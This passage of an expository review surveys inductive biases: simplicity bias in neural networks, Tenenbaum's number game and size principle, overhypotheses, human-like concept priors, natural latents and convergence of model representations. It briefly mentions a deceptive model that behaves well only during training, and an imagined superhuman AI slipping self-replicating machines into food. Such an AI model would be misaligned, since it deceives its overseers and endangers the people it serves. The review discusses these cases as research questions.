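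They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. The network with the strong bias did well on simple target functions, and the one with the weaker bias did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets. The prior measured before training, combined with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well. The general pattern was similar on standard sets of small images, but those systems were too large for the full calculation.

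A network with many parameters can still compute a simple function. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. One likely reason is that a simple function leaves many parameters free to vary, so many settings produce it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's settings produce functions that a much narrower network could compute. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a study of large forecasting models, notes that larger networks often show a bias toward simple functions but that its exact mechanism is still unknown.

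The evidence about large language models is more mixed. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a test on GPT-4, by then an old model, using prompts containing examples of a logical function. When the examples fitted both a simple and a complex function, the model's answers followed the simple one on a case where the two gave different outputs. When the examples fitted only the complex function, its answers agreed more with the complex one.

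*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) describes cases in which models did not give the simplest explanation. In one puzzle with invented words, the hypothesis "every gomper is rainy" explains all the observations. A model gave that hypothesis but added "every dropant is rainy", which already follows because all dropants are gompers.

Researchers also disagree about how closely this bias resembles Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with a simplicity prior over all programs. Ebtekar and colleagues see "some indications" of such a bias in modern models and call for studying it in untrained networks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* rejects the comparison for language models. Results from Mingard's small networks and a few GPT-4 prompts can't settle the disagreement, because a trained language model's bias also comes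 from its training text.

### When simple functions generalise badly

A bias towards simplicity helps when the pattern to be learned is simple, as it was for Mingard's easier targets. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also hurt. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. In one artificial dataset, every feature predicted the label perfectly, but one needed only a single straight cut while the others needed several pieces. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. When there were 249 complex features, scrambling all of them did not affect how well the network separated the two classes, while scrambling the simple feature reduced its performance to chance.

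In another test, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four widely used image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it could predict only 95% of the labels and the complex features could predict all of them, and they scored about 95% on new cases. They reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately altered inputs, did not solve the problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The results show how extreme the bias can be, but not how often it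 is this extreme in practice.

The accounting of Marty and colleagues suggests one reason why a learner can choose a simple feature over a more accurate one. In Shah's dataset, the simple feature left a tenth of the cases to guesswork, which adds about a tenth of a bit per case. If a complex feature took 1,000 more bits to learn, it would save that many bits only after 10,000 cases.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. A digit's colour predicted the answer imperfectly. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. To estimate a feature's description length, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, then added up the extra errors, measured in bits, that the networks made before learning it. They used these estimates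 to calculate the dataset size at which networks should switch from one feature to another. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

Part of this agreement comes from how simplicity is measured, since a feature counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. But the theory also predicted how the switching point would move when the researchers changed how reliable a feature was.

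Simplicity bias can do harm without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that this may happen even when the data are balanced between groups, if one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes a remedy for language models. A small model trains briefly on the data, and the examples it learns quickly count as easy. The designers then repeat or rephrase the difficult examples in the main model's training data. This can weaken an easy feature's advantage only if some of those examples require a different feature.

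The bias that works best also varies with the subject. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models after changing their activation functions, the curves that determine how each artificial neuron responds to its input. They adjusted the curves to one dataset, then trained new models with the curves fixed. On all seven datasets, models did better with curves adjusted to that dataset, but curves adjusted for mathematics made models worse at natural language and code. Only 128 numbers carried over from one model to the next, so a small change in design can alter what a network learns easily. The largest models had 120 million parameters, and the effect may be weaker in bigger ones.

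### Is the simplest rule the one a person meant?

Preferring the simplest rule excludes most gerrymandered extensions, because an extension with no pattern can only be described case by case, which takes far more bits than stating an orderly rule. But spurious features are often orderly too, and simpler than the features people have in mind. A network that sorts birds into water birds and land birds can do quite well by checking for water in the background, which is easier than recognising the bird.

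The intended rule is sometimes neither the simplest nor the most accurate on the training data. In another experiment by Marty and colleagues, each digit also carried a small watermark. The watermarks were arbitrary patterns that differed between sources of data, and a network that memorised them could predict the labels better than it could from shape alone. With a moderate amount of data, the preference for simplicity led networks to rely on shape, because the watermarks were still too complex to be worth learning. With more data of the same kind, the networks switched to the watermarks, which would mislead them on pictures from a new source.

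People's concepts also have real exceptions. Someone's idea of a tidy room might be that everything is put away except the half-finished jigsaw on the table. This rule has the same form as "brightness, except for this photograph". If the learner sees the jigsaw only once, the shortest description may leave out the exception, and the learner will then put the jigsaw away. The learner can't tell from description length whether the person meant an exception or whether it only makes a wrong rule fit the data. Simplicity is even more limited for inferring preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that it cannot separate what people want from how they plan.

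The problem also arises for a system's own goals. A model that shares its designers' aims and one that only behaves well during training can fit the same training data. Neither model's goal is obviously shorter to describe in the network's internal representation. UK AISI treats the question of which architectures and training methods favour helpful over deceptive behaviour as open.

Marty and colleagues note that description length depends on what the learner already knows, so earlier training can shorten the description of a complex feature. A person can say "tank" in one short word, but a network that starts from pixels needs a rule that covers shapes, sizes and viewpoints. A network that has already learned to recognise vehicles can express the same rule much more briefly. The simplest rule is therefore more likely to be the intended one when the same concepts are simple for both the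 learner and the person.

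## Priors taken from how people learn concepts

Most people who hear that a hidden rule accepts 2, 8, 16 and 64 guess "powers of two". Countless other rules fit the four numbers, yet people largely agree. A machine that shared the prior behind these guesses should make fewer mistakes when a person teaches it by example. Psychologists have tried to describe that prior formally, and engineers have tried to train neural networks to share it, mostly using numbers and coloured shapes.

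### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied these guesses with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and rates how likely the program is to accept each of 30 others.

After seeing only the number 16, the eight participants gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to 1 and nearly everything else close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple arithmetical rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, and rated numbers more than two or three beyond them below one half.

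Many psychologists explained such results with two mental systems, one for rules and one for similarity. Tenenbaum derived both patterns from a single calculation. His model starts with 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Of these, 5,050 are intervals such as "15 to 24", and the rest are mathematical properties such as odd numbers, primes and multiples of small numbers. The mathematical properties share half of the prior equally. The intervals get the other half, with more for those of medium length. The model weighs each hypothesis by its prior and by how well it explains the examples. To judge a new number, the model adds up the weights of all the hypotheses that contain that number.

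### The size principle

How well a hypothesis explains the examples depends on its size. Suppose the program accepts a set h with |h| members, and someone picks a member at random to show the learner. The chance of picking any particular member is 1/|h|. For n independent picks, the probability of the examples is therefore

(1/|h|)^n if they all belong to h, and 0 otherwise.

Smaller sets that fit the examples make them more probable, and this advantage multiplies with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. For the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64, it gives these results:

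| Hypothesis | Members | Probability of the four examples | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | the same |
| powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2.1 times higher |
| powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5.1 times higher |

One example favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by only 50/6, or about 8 to 1. The ratio rises to 69 to 1 after two examples and to (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, after four, because four powers of two in a row would be a remarkable coincidence if the program accepted every even number. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the shortest interval that fits has 8 members and "15 to 24" has 10, so the ratio is only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals then keep some weight, which is why the ratings fall gradually.

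The last two rows of the table show that the size principle also favours gerrymandered rules over "powers of two", because leaving out a number that hasn't appeared makes a set smaller. "Powers of two except 4 and 32", which Tenenbaum mentions as logically possible but psychologically implausible, contains exactly the four examples, so no rule that fits them can be smaller. A learner that used only size would always choose a rule that just lists its examples.

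Only the prior can exclude these rules, though it doesn't have to be strong. "Powers of two except 32" ends up less probable than "powers of two" if its prior is less than about half as large. A simplicity prior would be enough, because specifying which of the six powers to leave out takes about 2.6 bits, which divides the prior by six. Tenenbaum's prior gives such rules zero probability. He chose his 5,083 hypotheses from the 2^100 possible sets to match the kinds of sets found in studies of how people judge the similarity of small numbers.

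This is a hard bias, so if the program really did skip 32, the model could never discover it. A person might start to wonder after twenty random examples without a 32, since twenty draws from all six powers would miss it only 2.6% of the time.

In the original experiment, the full model explained 91% of the variation (R²) in people's average ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size term and 47% for one that always chose the smallest hypothesis. Tenenbaum found similar results for words. People who saw one dalmatian labeled "blicket" were unsure how far the word extended, but after seeing three dalmatians, most restricted it to dalmatians. When they saw three different kinds of dog, they extended it to dogs in general.

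### When examples come from somewhere else

The size principle depends on how someone chose the examples. Suppose a person picks four numbers at random from 1 to 100, gets 2, 8, 16 and 64, and the program accepts all four. The probability of picking those numbers is (1/100)^4 whatever the program's rule is, and every rule that contains all four predicts four acceptances. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" therefore explain the result equally well, and "powers of two" loses its lead of 4,800 to 1. The learner has to rely on its prior until it sees a result that fits only one of them, such as a rejected 10.

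Researchers call the first case strong sampling and the second weak sampling. A parent who points out three dogs to teach the word "dog" is using strong sampling, while someone who labels whatever photographs a camera took is using weak sampling. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* applies the distinction to grammar. A learner who assumes that the sentences it hears come from the language can treat a construction's absence as a sign that it is ungrammatical, but one who assumes nothing about their source can't, and may need explicit corrections.

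Assuming strong sampling when it is false can be worse than ignoring sampling. Suppose half of all possible tank photographs are sunny, and the learner in the tank story sees fifty photographs of tanks, all sunny. If it treats them as a random sample of the concept, the size principle favours "tanks in sunshine" over "tanks" by 2^50, or about a quadrillion to one. But the photographs were all sunny only because someone took them on a sunny day.

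People take sampling into account, but not reliably. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners saw the same examples of a new word but generalised differently depending on whether the person who chose the examples knew the word's meaning. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested how people extend a property from some categories to others. Participants followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently. According to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, telling people a story about where examples came from has less effect than combining instructions with extra examples that fit the story.

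### How well the model predicts people

Two later studies used a much larger collection of human answers, published by Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi in 2016, that covers 255 sets of examples. The studies' results support the size principle less strongly than the original eight people's answers did.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, scored each model from 0 to 1 by how far its predictions were from people's answers, where lower is better. The standard model scored 0.36, or 0.30 after they adjusted its settings to the data. A version without the size term scored 0.33, slightly better than the unadjusted standard model. Averaging over hypotheses mattered far more, since a version that used only the most probable hypothesis scored 0.60.

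In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between Tenenbaum's model and people's answers on 51 sets. Fitting a separate prior weight for each of the model's hypotheses, using other sets from the same data, raised the correlation only to 0.67. Also fitting the probability that each hypothesis assigned to each number raised it to 0.78. This suggests that much of the error came from assuming that every member of a concept is an equally likely example, though the more flexible version had over half a million parameters and could have improved for other reasons.

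Given the examples 66 and 78, the size principle favours "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by (50/16)^2, or about 10 to 1, because there are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers. Tenenbaum's model followed this principle, but people mostly missed the "multiples of 6" rule or found it less convincing, and their answers fitted "even numbers" better. Given 8, 80 and 48, the model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89, while people also accepted even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and every number in the eighties. People seem to favour rules that come to mind easily, even when a rule that takes more arithmetic fits the examples more tightly.

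Bazigaran and Sohn also gave the game to language models from 2024. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, found rules from three or four examples, but when it saw only one, such as 43, it usually accepted little beyond that number. Its answers were closest to those of a model that had no prior and chose the hypothesis that made the examples most probable. This fits the size principle, which without a prior favours a hypothesis that only lists the examples. The prompts asked for immediate yes-or-no answers, and current models are far more capable, so the result may not apply to them.

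### Overhypotheses and the shape bias

Tenenbaum wrote his prior by hand, but people must get part of theirs from experience. Goodman used the word "overhypothesis" for a generalisation about what kind of generalisation to expect. Someone who has learned that all balls are round and all building blocks are square may also form the overhypothesis that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. This applies even to words they have never heard, so one example of a new word can teach them a lot.

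Young children tend to generalise new nouns by shape, and *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises the main experiments. In a 1988 study, Barbara Landau and colleagues gave two- and three-year-olds a new noun for an object, and the children extended it to objects of the same shape in preference to objects of the same size or texture. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories defined by shape. The children first learned the individual names, then began to sort new objects by shape. This shape bias is therefore at least partly learned from earlier words.

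Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Tenenbaum gave a mathematical account in 2007. Each category has its own mix of shapes, and a number α describes how varied these mixes usually are. If α is close to 0, nearly all members of a category have the same shape. If α is large, each category contains about the same mix as the world as a whole. After one example of a new category, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

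(1 + αb) / (1 + α),

where b is how common that shape is overall. With ten equally common shapes, b is 0.1. If α is 0.01, one example makes the learner 99% sure of the next member's shape. If α is 10, it is only 18% sure, barely more than if it had seen nothing. The learner estimates α from the categories it already knows, and it can do the same for colour and texture. A child whose toys come in many colours would find a large α for colour and a small one for shape.

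This is consistent with the argument by Ebtekar and colleagues that a learner gains nothing from earlier problems if every sequence of problems counts equally. The 2007 model assumes from the start that categories resemble one another, since they all share one α. Where that assumption fails, an overhypothesis misleads the learner. A kitchen robot that had learned its first fifty categories from cups, pans and spoons might expect shape to matter for the next one too, and so store a bottle of bleach with similarly shaped bottles of lemonade.

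Cacioli tested whether ordinary sequence prediction produces overhypotheses by training small language models (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The three invented adjectives stand for shape, colour and texture. Each of the 32 nouns had one fixed shape word, while its colour and texture words varied. Fitting Kemp's model to these sentences gave an α of 0.005, compared with 0.78 for a version of the text in which the stable feature differed from noun to noun. The original sentences therefore contained a pattern that the language models could have learned.

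Across 120 training runs, the models always ranked the right shape word above a wrong one for nouns they had seen. For new nouns, they scored between 51% and 52% on the main version of the text, where chance was 50%. Cacioli concludes that sequence prediction at this scale leads models to memorize examples but not to form overhypotheses.

The main test can't support that conclusion. The learner was given a new noun without any example and had to choose which of two shape words went with it. Nothing in the training text determines the answer, so a child with a perfect shape bias, or Kemp's model itself, would also score 50%. An overhypothesis helps only after the learner has seen at least one member of the new category.

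In a smaller test, Cacioli put the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before a question about zulls, and the correct shape word's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen, whichever noun came next. This is better evidence that the models hadn't learned an overhypothesis, but there is another possible explanation. The models had never trained on the new nouns and represented them almost identically, so they may have been unable to attach a shape to only one of them, whatever they had learned about shapes in general. Cacioli acknowledges that the repetitive sentences may also have encouraged shortcuts, so the question remains open even for small models.

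### Hypotheses written in English

A hand-written list like Tenenbaum's contains only the rules its designer thought of. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) replaced the list with English sentences. English can express almost any rule a person might mean, but it can also express unnatural ones like "odds but also 16", so the system still needs a prior.

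His system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the examples and proposes up to about 100 rules in English.
2. Another call to a language model translates each rule into a short computer program, which finds the numbers that the rule accepts.
3. The system weighs each rule by the size principle, with some allowance for error, and by a prior that depends on the English sentence.
4. It averages the predictions of all the rules, as Tenenbaum's model does.

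Ellis fitted the prior to human judgements. A standard text-embedding model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and the system learns how much each number should raise or lower the sentence's weight in the prior so that its predictions match people's answers. People don't have to explain their reasoning or say which rule they had in mind.

On Tenenbaum's original data, this system predicted people's ratings closely with 50 to 100 hypotheses, compared with more than 5,000 in the original model. It did significantly worse when it wrote its rules as Python programs, even with a fitted prior. However, the data consist of eight sets of examples with about 30 ratings each, and the system has around 400 adjustable parameters. Ellis tested it on held-out ratings, but they came from the same eight sets, so the test shows little about how well it would predict ratings for new sets.

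His second experiment, which is more convincing, used answers from 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object in the set", from groups of coloured shapes. The system explained 81% of the variation in people's answers to new sequences of examples and came within 3% of their accuracy. It did much better on both measures than GPT-4 alone. The fitted prior was essential here, because a prior taken directly from a language model depended more on a rule's wording than on its meaning.

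Ellis then tested two concepts that were not in the data, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen new participants learned both quickly. The system learned the first after two groups of shapes, as it had predicted people would. It learned the second after four groups, while people needed three. Another system, which built rules from 28 logical components, could not express either concept because its designers had not foreseen them.

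All of these concepts are abstract and easy to put into words, and Ellis excludes concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog". The system can only consider rules that its language model proposes. Adjusting the prior for accuracy alone made the system slightly more accurate than people but less like them.

### Descriptions as training targets

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested whether predicting people's descriptions of tasks changes what a network learns easily. Their network made these predictions during training, but it never stated a rule.

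The researchers first needed tasks that reflected human expectations. They showed people a 4-by-4 grid of red and white squares with one square hidden. Each person guessed the hidden colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next person received the result with another square hidden. Over many rounds, the grids drifted towards patterns that people expect, such as lines and letter shapes. For comparison, the researchers trained a small network to predict hidden squares in these grids with over 99% accuracy, then let it generate grids by the same procedure. The two kinds of grid had similar statistics but looked different to people.

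In the task, a player uncovers squares one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few white ones as possible. People did better on the grids that came from people, but a network trained only on those grids did better on the machine-made ones. The network had learned the statistics of the grids that came from people, but not the expectations that produced those statistics.

The researchers then collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of 500 human grids and trained new networks to predict a numerical summary of a description while playing. These networks did better than the original on human grids and worse on machine-made ones, as people do. Descriptions that listed the position of every red square did not have this effect, although they specify the grid completely. The difference must therefore come from how people described the grids, with words like "U shape"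 that group several squares into one idea.

Computer programs that draw the grids gave a similar result. When the programs could reuse subroutines that a learning system had found in earlier programs, networks trained to predict these programs did significantly better on human grids. With only basic drawing commands, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). However, one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two methods differ. Grids that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when subroutines were available, which supports the idea that people and the program learner had found some of the same patterns.

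The experiment shows that human descriptions can change a small network's inductive bias in a world of sixteen squares. Kumar and colleagues note that collecting enough descriptions becomes very expensive as the tasks get larger. Modern language models have trained on vast amounts of human description, but the experiment doesn't show whether this training gives them the same bias.

### Copying people's mistakes

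Lake and colleagues combined a hand-written prior with human data. They first trained a network with 30 million parameters on 100,000 artificial number games generated by Tenenbaum's model, until its predictions were almost identical to the model's. They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 sets of examples. On 51 held-out sets, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model. A network trained only on the human answers reached 0.54, so the 178 sets were too few for it to learn the prior from scratch.

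Training on human answers made the network better at predicting people but not at finding the right rule. On the logical concepts that Ellis had also used, it chose the correct answer 69% of the time both before and after this training. People were right 78% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 56%. When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people also picked other blue objects, and the network learned to do the same.

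A prior copied from human learners thus includes their mistakes. These matter less when the teacher is an ordinary person. The experimenters chose these logical rules partly because they were difficult, while an ordinary person probably has an ordinary concept in mind and chooses examples that another person would understand. But a doctor or a lawyer may mean something that most people would guess wrongly from their examples, and a learner with an average person's prior would guess wrongly too.

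Learning from a few examples also looks attractive for teaching values. *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a forum post, proposes that a system should store a few examples of good actions and reinterpret them as it learns more about the world. A comment on the post imagines an AI with superhuman engineering ability that must make a new burrito after seeing millions of acceptable and unacceptable ones. The AI could make one that contains a tiny self-replicating machine but resembles the acceptable burritos in every other way.

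Nobody could have made a burrito containing such machines, so their absence from millions of acceptable burritos is not evidence of whether people would want one. It would be strong evidence against including one if the examples were a random sample of everything people would accept. The learner also needs a hypothesis that separates the two kinds of burrito. Someone replying in the same discussion doubts that even a superintelligence would learn to represent "safe to eat" from a million detailed scans of burritos, and suggests letting it see what happens to the people who eat them.

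## Whether learners and people come to share concepts

People who saw three dalmatians called "blicket" could restrict the word to dalmatians because they already noticed breeds of dog. A system that described each animal only by its weight and the time of the photograph would need far more examples, and might never find the intended rule. Any prior over rules therefore depends on the features a learner already has. If learning systems and people tended to arrive at the same features independently, designers would not have to supply much of the human prior themselves. Otherwise, someone has to teach the system the features as well as the concept.

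### How similarity carries a label to new cases

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that steals some candy and gets a penalty. Its owner hopes it will now avoid other acts that people would consider similar. Whether it does depends on which acts are similar to stealing candy in the robot's representation.

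They work through a small case in which a learner knows the scores y₀ and y₁ of two actions and must predict the score of a third. A standard method, Gaussian process regression, predicts

s(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + r),

where s is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, r is the similarity of the old ones to each other, and every action has a similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose both old actions scored −40, and people would put s at 0.6 and r at 0.5. The prediction is then −32, a clear warning. A learner that puts s at 0.1 predicts about −5 from the same two penalties, so it treats the new action as nearly harmless. If it gets s right but puts r at 0.1, it predicts about −44, which is much closer. Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Wrong similarities between old and new cases do more damage than wrong similarities among the old ones.

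### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that learners and people will often share features because the world favours some features over others. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world has short summaries. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, and a few numbers capture the details that do.
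2. Many different learners find these summaries.
3. Human concepts are among them.

Wentworth's slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, use a gas to illustrate the claim about the world. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but someone who wants to know how hard it pushes on a piston needs only its temperature, volume and amount. In the slides' numerical example, the strongest statistical link has a strength of about 598,000, the next 121 and the third 0.19, so one or two numbers account for nearly all of the connection.

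Even if short summaries exist, some learners might not find them. A system with enough memory might store the details instead, and a system that only touches objects can't learn their colours. Some human concepts might also be missing from the summaries that learners agree on. Yudkowsky makes this kind of objection when he argues that the boundaries of value terms depend on human purposes.

If all three claims hold, a few examples can be enough, because the learner only has to pick the intended concept from a fairly short list. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes this argument about babies, who learn new words from a handful of examples. The paper concludes that a baby must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before it hears the word.

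### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give a mathematical definition of a summary that different learners could share. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing the quantity itself, and they call it natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, the different parts of the data are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

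Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If 700 of the first batch are heads, she should expect about 700 heads in the second. But if she knew that the coin's chance of heads was exactly 0.7, the first batch would not improve her prediction of the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Either batch lets her estimate the bias only to within about 0.03, so the bias meets the redundancy condition approximately and is an approximate natural latent.

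Other summaries of the tosses meet only one of the conditions. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch is easy to guess from the second. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. But knowing which did doesn't make the batches independent. Carol would still expect many more heads in the second batch if the first had 900 heads than if it had 510. The complete list of the first 1,000 results does make the batches independent, because it leaves nothing more to learn from the first batch, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second.

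Their main theorem is that any latent meeting the mediation condition determines any latent meeting the redundancy condition. The mediating latent must carry everything the two batches have in common, including any quantity that Carol can recover from either batch alone. For example, the coin's bias determines which side wins a batch, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

This gives two learners a guarantee of translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches, and each uses some latent that makes the batches independent. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob's latent might be the full list of results from either batch, so to guarantee a translation, Alice's must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires that it can be worked out from either list alone.

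Natural latents don't always exist. An exact natural latent requires a strict constraint that links the parts and leaves them otherwise independent, so in most interesting cases the latent is only approximate.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, which is a more serious limit for a learner with few examples. A learner that projects "grue" and one that projects "green" expect different colours after time t, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It explains how two learners with the same expectations might describe them in translatable terms, but the learners need some other bias to reach those expectations.

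A guaranteed translation may also be hard to compute. If Bob stores all 1,000 results, they approximately determine the bias, but none of his features corresponds to it. He could need many labelled coins to learn a rule that Alice learns from two. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited bandwidth to form natural latents because these are the smallest summaries that suffice. Their argument is plausible but informal, and it is not part of the theorem.

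### Do trained models converge?

The best-known evidence that many learners find the same features comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that neural networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things.

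Two networks may represent a picture with different numbers of features, so Huh and colleagues compared which pictures each network placed close together. For each picture, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. If a language model represents a lighthouse caption as similar to harbour captions, a vision model that matches it will represent the lighthouse picture as similar to the harbour pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, even though many of the vision models had never been trained on text. They suggest that each extra task a model learns rules out some representations, and that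 larger models are more likely to reach the best of those that remain.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that larger models can look more alike by chance. A wide network describes each input with many numbers, and some common similarity scores rise when there are many numbers and few inputs, even if the two networks have nothing in common. A deep network has more layers to compare, so researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers are more likely to find a high score by chance.

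To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled comparisons rarely exceeded. They tested 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images.

The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. For the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of these neighbours by chance, however wide they were.

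Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one. Their evidence for agreement on neighbours is strong, but their evidence against wider agreement is weaker because 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also argue that correcting the maximum over layers could itself have removed the trend, which would leave open whether models converge globally.

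Two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others, as noted in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). This is another case of underdetermination, in features rather than labels. Two models might group ordinary Wikipedia pictures the same way but disagree about strange ones, just as the networks of D'Amour and colleagues had similar test scores but behaved differently under changed conditions.

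Even real agreement may come from something other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA score of 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. The study attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture and shared text. It also found that trained models agreed most in how they represented the input, especially on hard problems where their reasoning failed. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be unreliable without correction, so the comparison should be repeated with neighbour lists. Still, it shows that a high similarity score is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same things.

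Nearly all of these models also learned from photographs people took and text people wrote. Such data may help a system share human concepts, but it makes the results much weaker evidence that the world alone would lead any learner to the same concepts.

Researchers disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what the models converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that representations can't converge to the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation.

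*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older difficulty from philosophy. If an internal feature responds to cats and also to small dogs at dusk, it might stand for "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly stand for "cat or small dog at dusk". Two networks could share the feature exactly, and their similarity score would be the same under either interpretation. Choosing between the interpretations requires looking at how the system uses the feature.

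### Object concepts and value concepts

Tests of convergence mostly use pictures and captions of visible things, so they provide little evidence about concepts like harm or fairness. The closest evidence comes from Wynn and colleagues, who asked people how similar 50 everyday actions were, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee, and compared their answers with similarities from 20 language models available by 2024. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so the models' similarities were far from people's for these actions. But the correlations measure agreement with people, not between models, and Wynn and colleagues did not run the same test on objects, so the results don't settle whether value concepts converge less than object concepts. Ponde and colleagues' finding that hate speech formed no distinct cluster doesn't settle the question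 either.

Natural latents suggest why the two kinds of concept might differ. An observer could identify a tank from any one of its outline, its tracks or the noise of its engine. A broken promise may leave almost no physical evidence apart from what people think and say about it. A learner with only physical measurements would then have little reason to form the concept.

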